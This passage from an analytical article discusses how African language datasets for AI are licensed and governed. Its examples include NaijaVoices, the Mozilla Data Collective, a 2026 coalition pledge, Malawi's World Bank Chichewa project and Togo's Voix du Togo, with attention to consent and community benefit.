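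Defenders of restriction can reasonably reply that some data will never appear on open terms. Rajab and colleagues cite a project that created more than 5,000 sentences in a dialect of Oshiwambo, a Namibian language, with English translations. The team never released them because no existing licence would have ensured that the people who made the data benefited. This is only one case, but it shows that comparing how widely people use open and restricted datasets misses the data that owners withhold.

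A project can offer its data on more than one set of terms. NaijaVoices, a collection of over 1,800 hours of speech in Nigerian languages, is free for research, while companies must make an agreement that supports the communities. A community could also keep tighter control of its stories but let every developer use its safety prompts, since its own members benefit when chatbots refuse properly. The Mozilla Data Collective, a platform for sharing datasets, lets communities upload data on their own terms. Its chief executive, E.M. Lewis-Jong, calls training on text scraped from the web AI's "original sin" in ABC News' *Gates Foundation launches coalition for more representative language data sets for AI* (2026). Not everyone on the platform chooses tight restrictions. One set of recordings in Tem, a language of Togo, is available under a Creative Commons licence in Mozilla Data Collective's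 *Common Voice Scripted Speech 24.0*.

There is very little evidence on whether developers will accept restrictive terms. In April 2026, Tarkowski described Nwulite Obodo as a single licence applied to a single dataset. CIPIT's *NOODL* mentions that the licence was used for Dholuo data at Maseno University in Kenya in 2025. There seems to be no public example of a leading AI company paying for data under any of the three licences. The companies are willing to spend money on speech data. Google, for example, is funding an effort to record more than 150,000 hours across India. But a company that funds its own collection has more influence over the terms than one that licenses somebody else's data.

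In September 2026, 60 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation, set a goal of making AI usable within five years for 3.4 billion people whose languages current models serve poorly. Lelapa AI, one of the companies behind Esethu, and the Mozilla Data Collective also signed. In the joint statement, the Gates Foundation's *Ensuring AI speaks everyone's language*, the signatories promise shared data under open licences and practices that protect consent and data sovereignty. These promises conflict whenever a community wants to charge a developer or turn it away, and the statement doesn't specify which takes priority. The signatories may settle this when they work out the coalition's governance, which they plan to do over the coming year (Gates Foundation, *Global organizations announce five-year goal to help more than 3 billion people*, 2026).

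### Public projects in Malawi and Togo

Nation Online's *World Bank picks Malawi for first local language AI project* (2026) reports that Malawi is the first country in a World Bank project, supported by Gates Foundation money, to help AI models understand local languages. The project starts with Chichewa. Nyasa Times' *Malawi Set for AI Breakthrough* (2026) quotes the programme's manager, Holly Krambeck, as saying the team has gathered material from radio stations, media houses and government information services. Nation Publications, a newspaper publisher, is one contributor.

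Using media companies' recordings is a quick way for the project to get a lot of good Chichewa, and the companies can presumably license what they own. But their permission isn't consent from everyone on the recordings. A listener who phoned a radio station five years ago to talk about her marriage agreed to a broadcast, and couldn't have known that a language model might be trained on the call. The project could leave out phone-ins, but it would lose some of its most natural speech. Nyasa Times doesn't report who will hold the collection or under what licence.

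Togo asks people directly for language data through Voix du Togo ("Voices of Togo"), which began with a pilot in Ewe, Kabiyè and Moba. The government hopes to cover about 50 languages. People register with a phone number, then earn money by reading aloud, transcribing, translating and checking each other's work (Togonews, 2026). Linguists and the communities validate the results, and field agents visit areas where phones and internet access are scarce. According to AfriqueITNews' *Le Togo lance « Voix du Togo »* (2026), the first phase aims for 50 hours of audio and 6,000 translated sentences per language. With 500 speakers across the three languages, each would record an average of only 18 minutes.

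On the five-level scale, the project looks closer to level 2 than level 5, because a ministry and its partners started and designed it, while the communities supply and check the data. The minister in charge, Cina Lawson, speaks of "sovereign" AI tools, but the project also plans to release open-source models that anyone could use, including foreign companies. Those aims are compatible if sovereignty means Togo can build its own tools, but not if it means Togo controls who else benefits. The public reports don't name an owner or a licence for the recordings. Since contributors register with a phone number, the government could at least contact them before allowing a use they didn't agree to.
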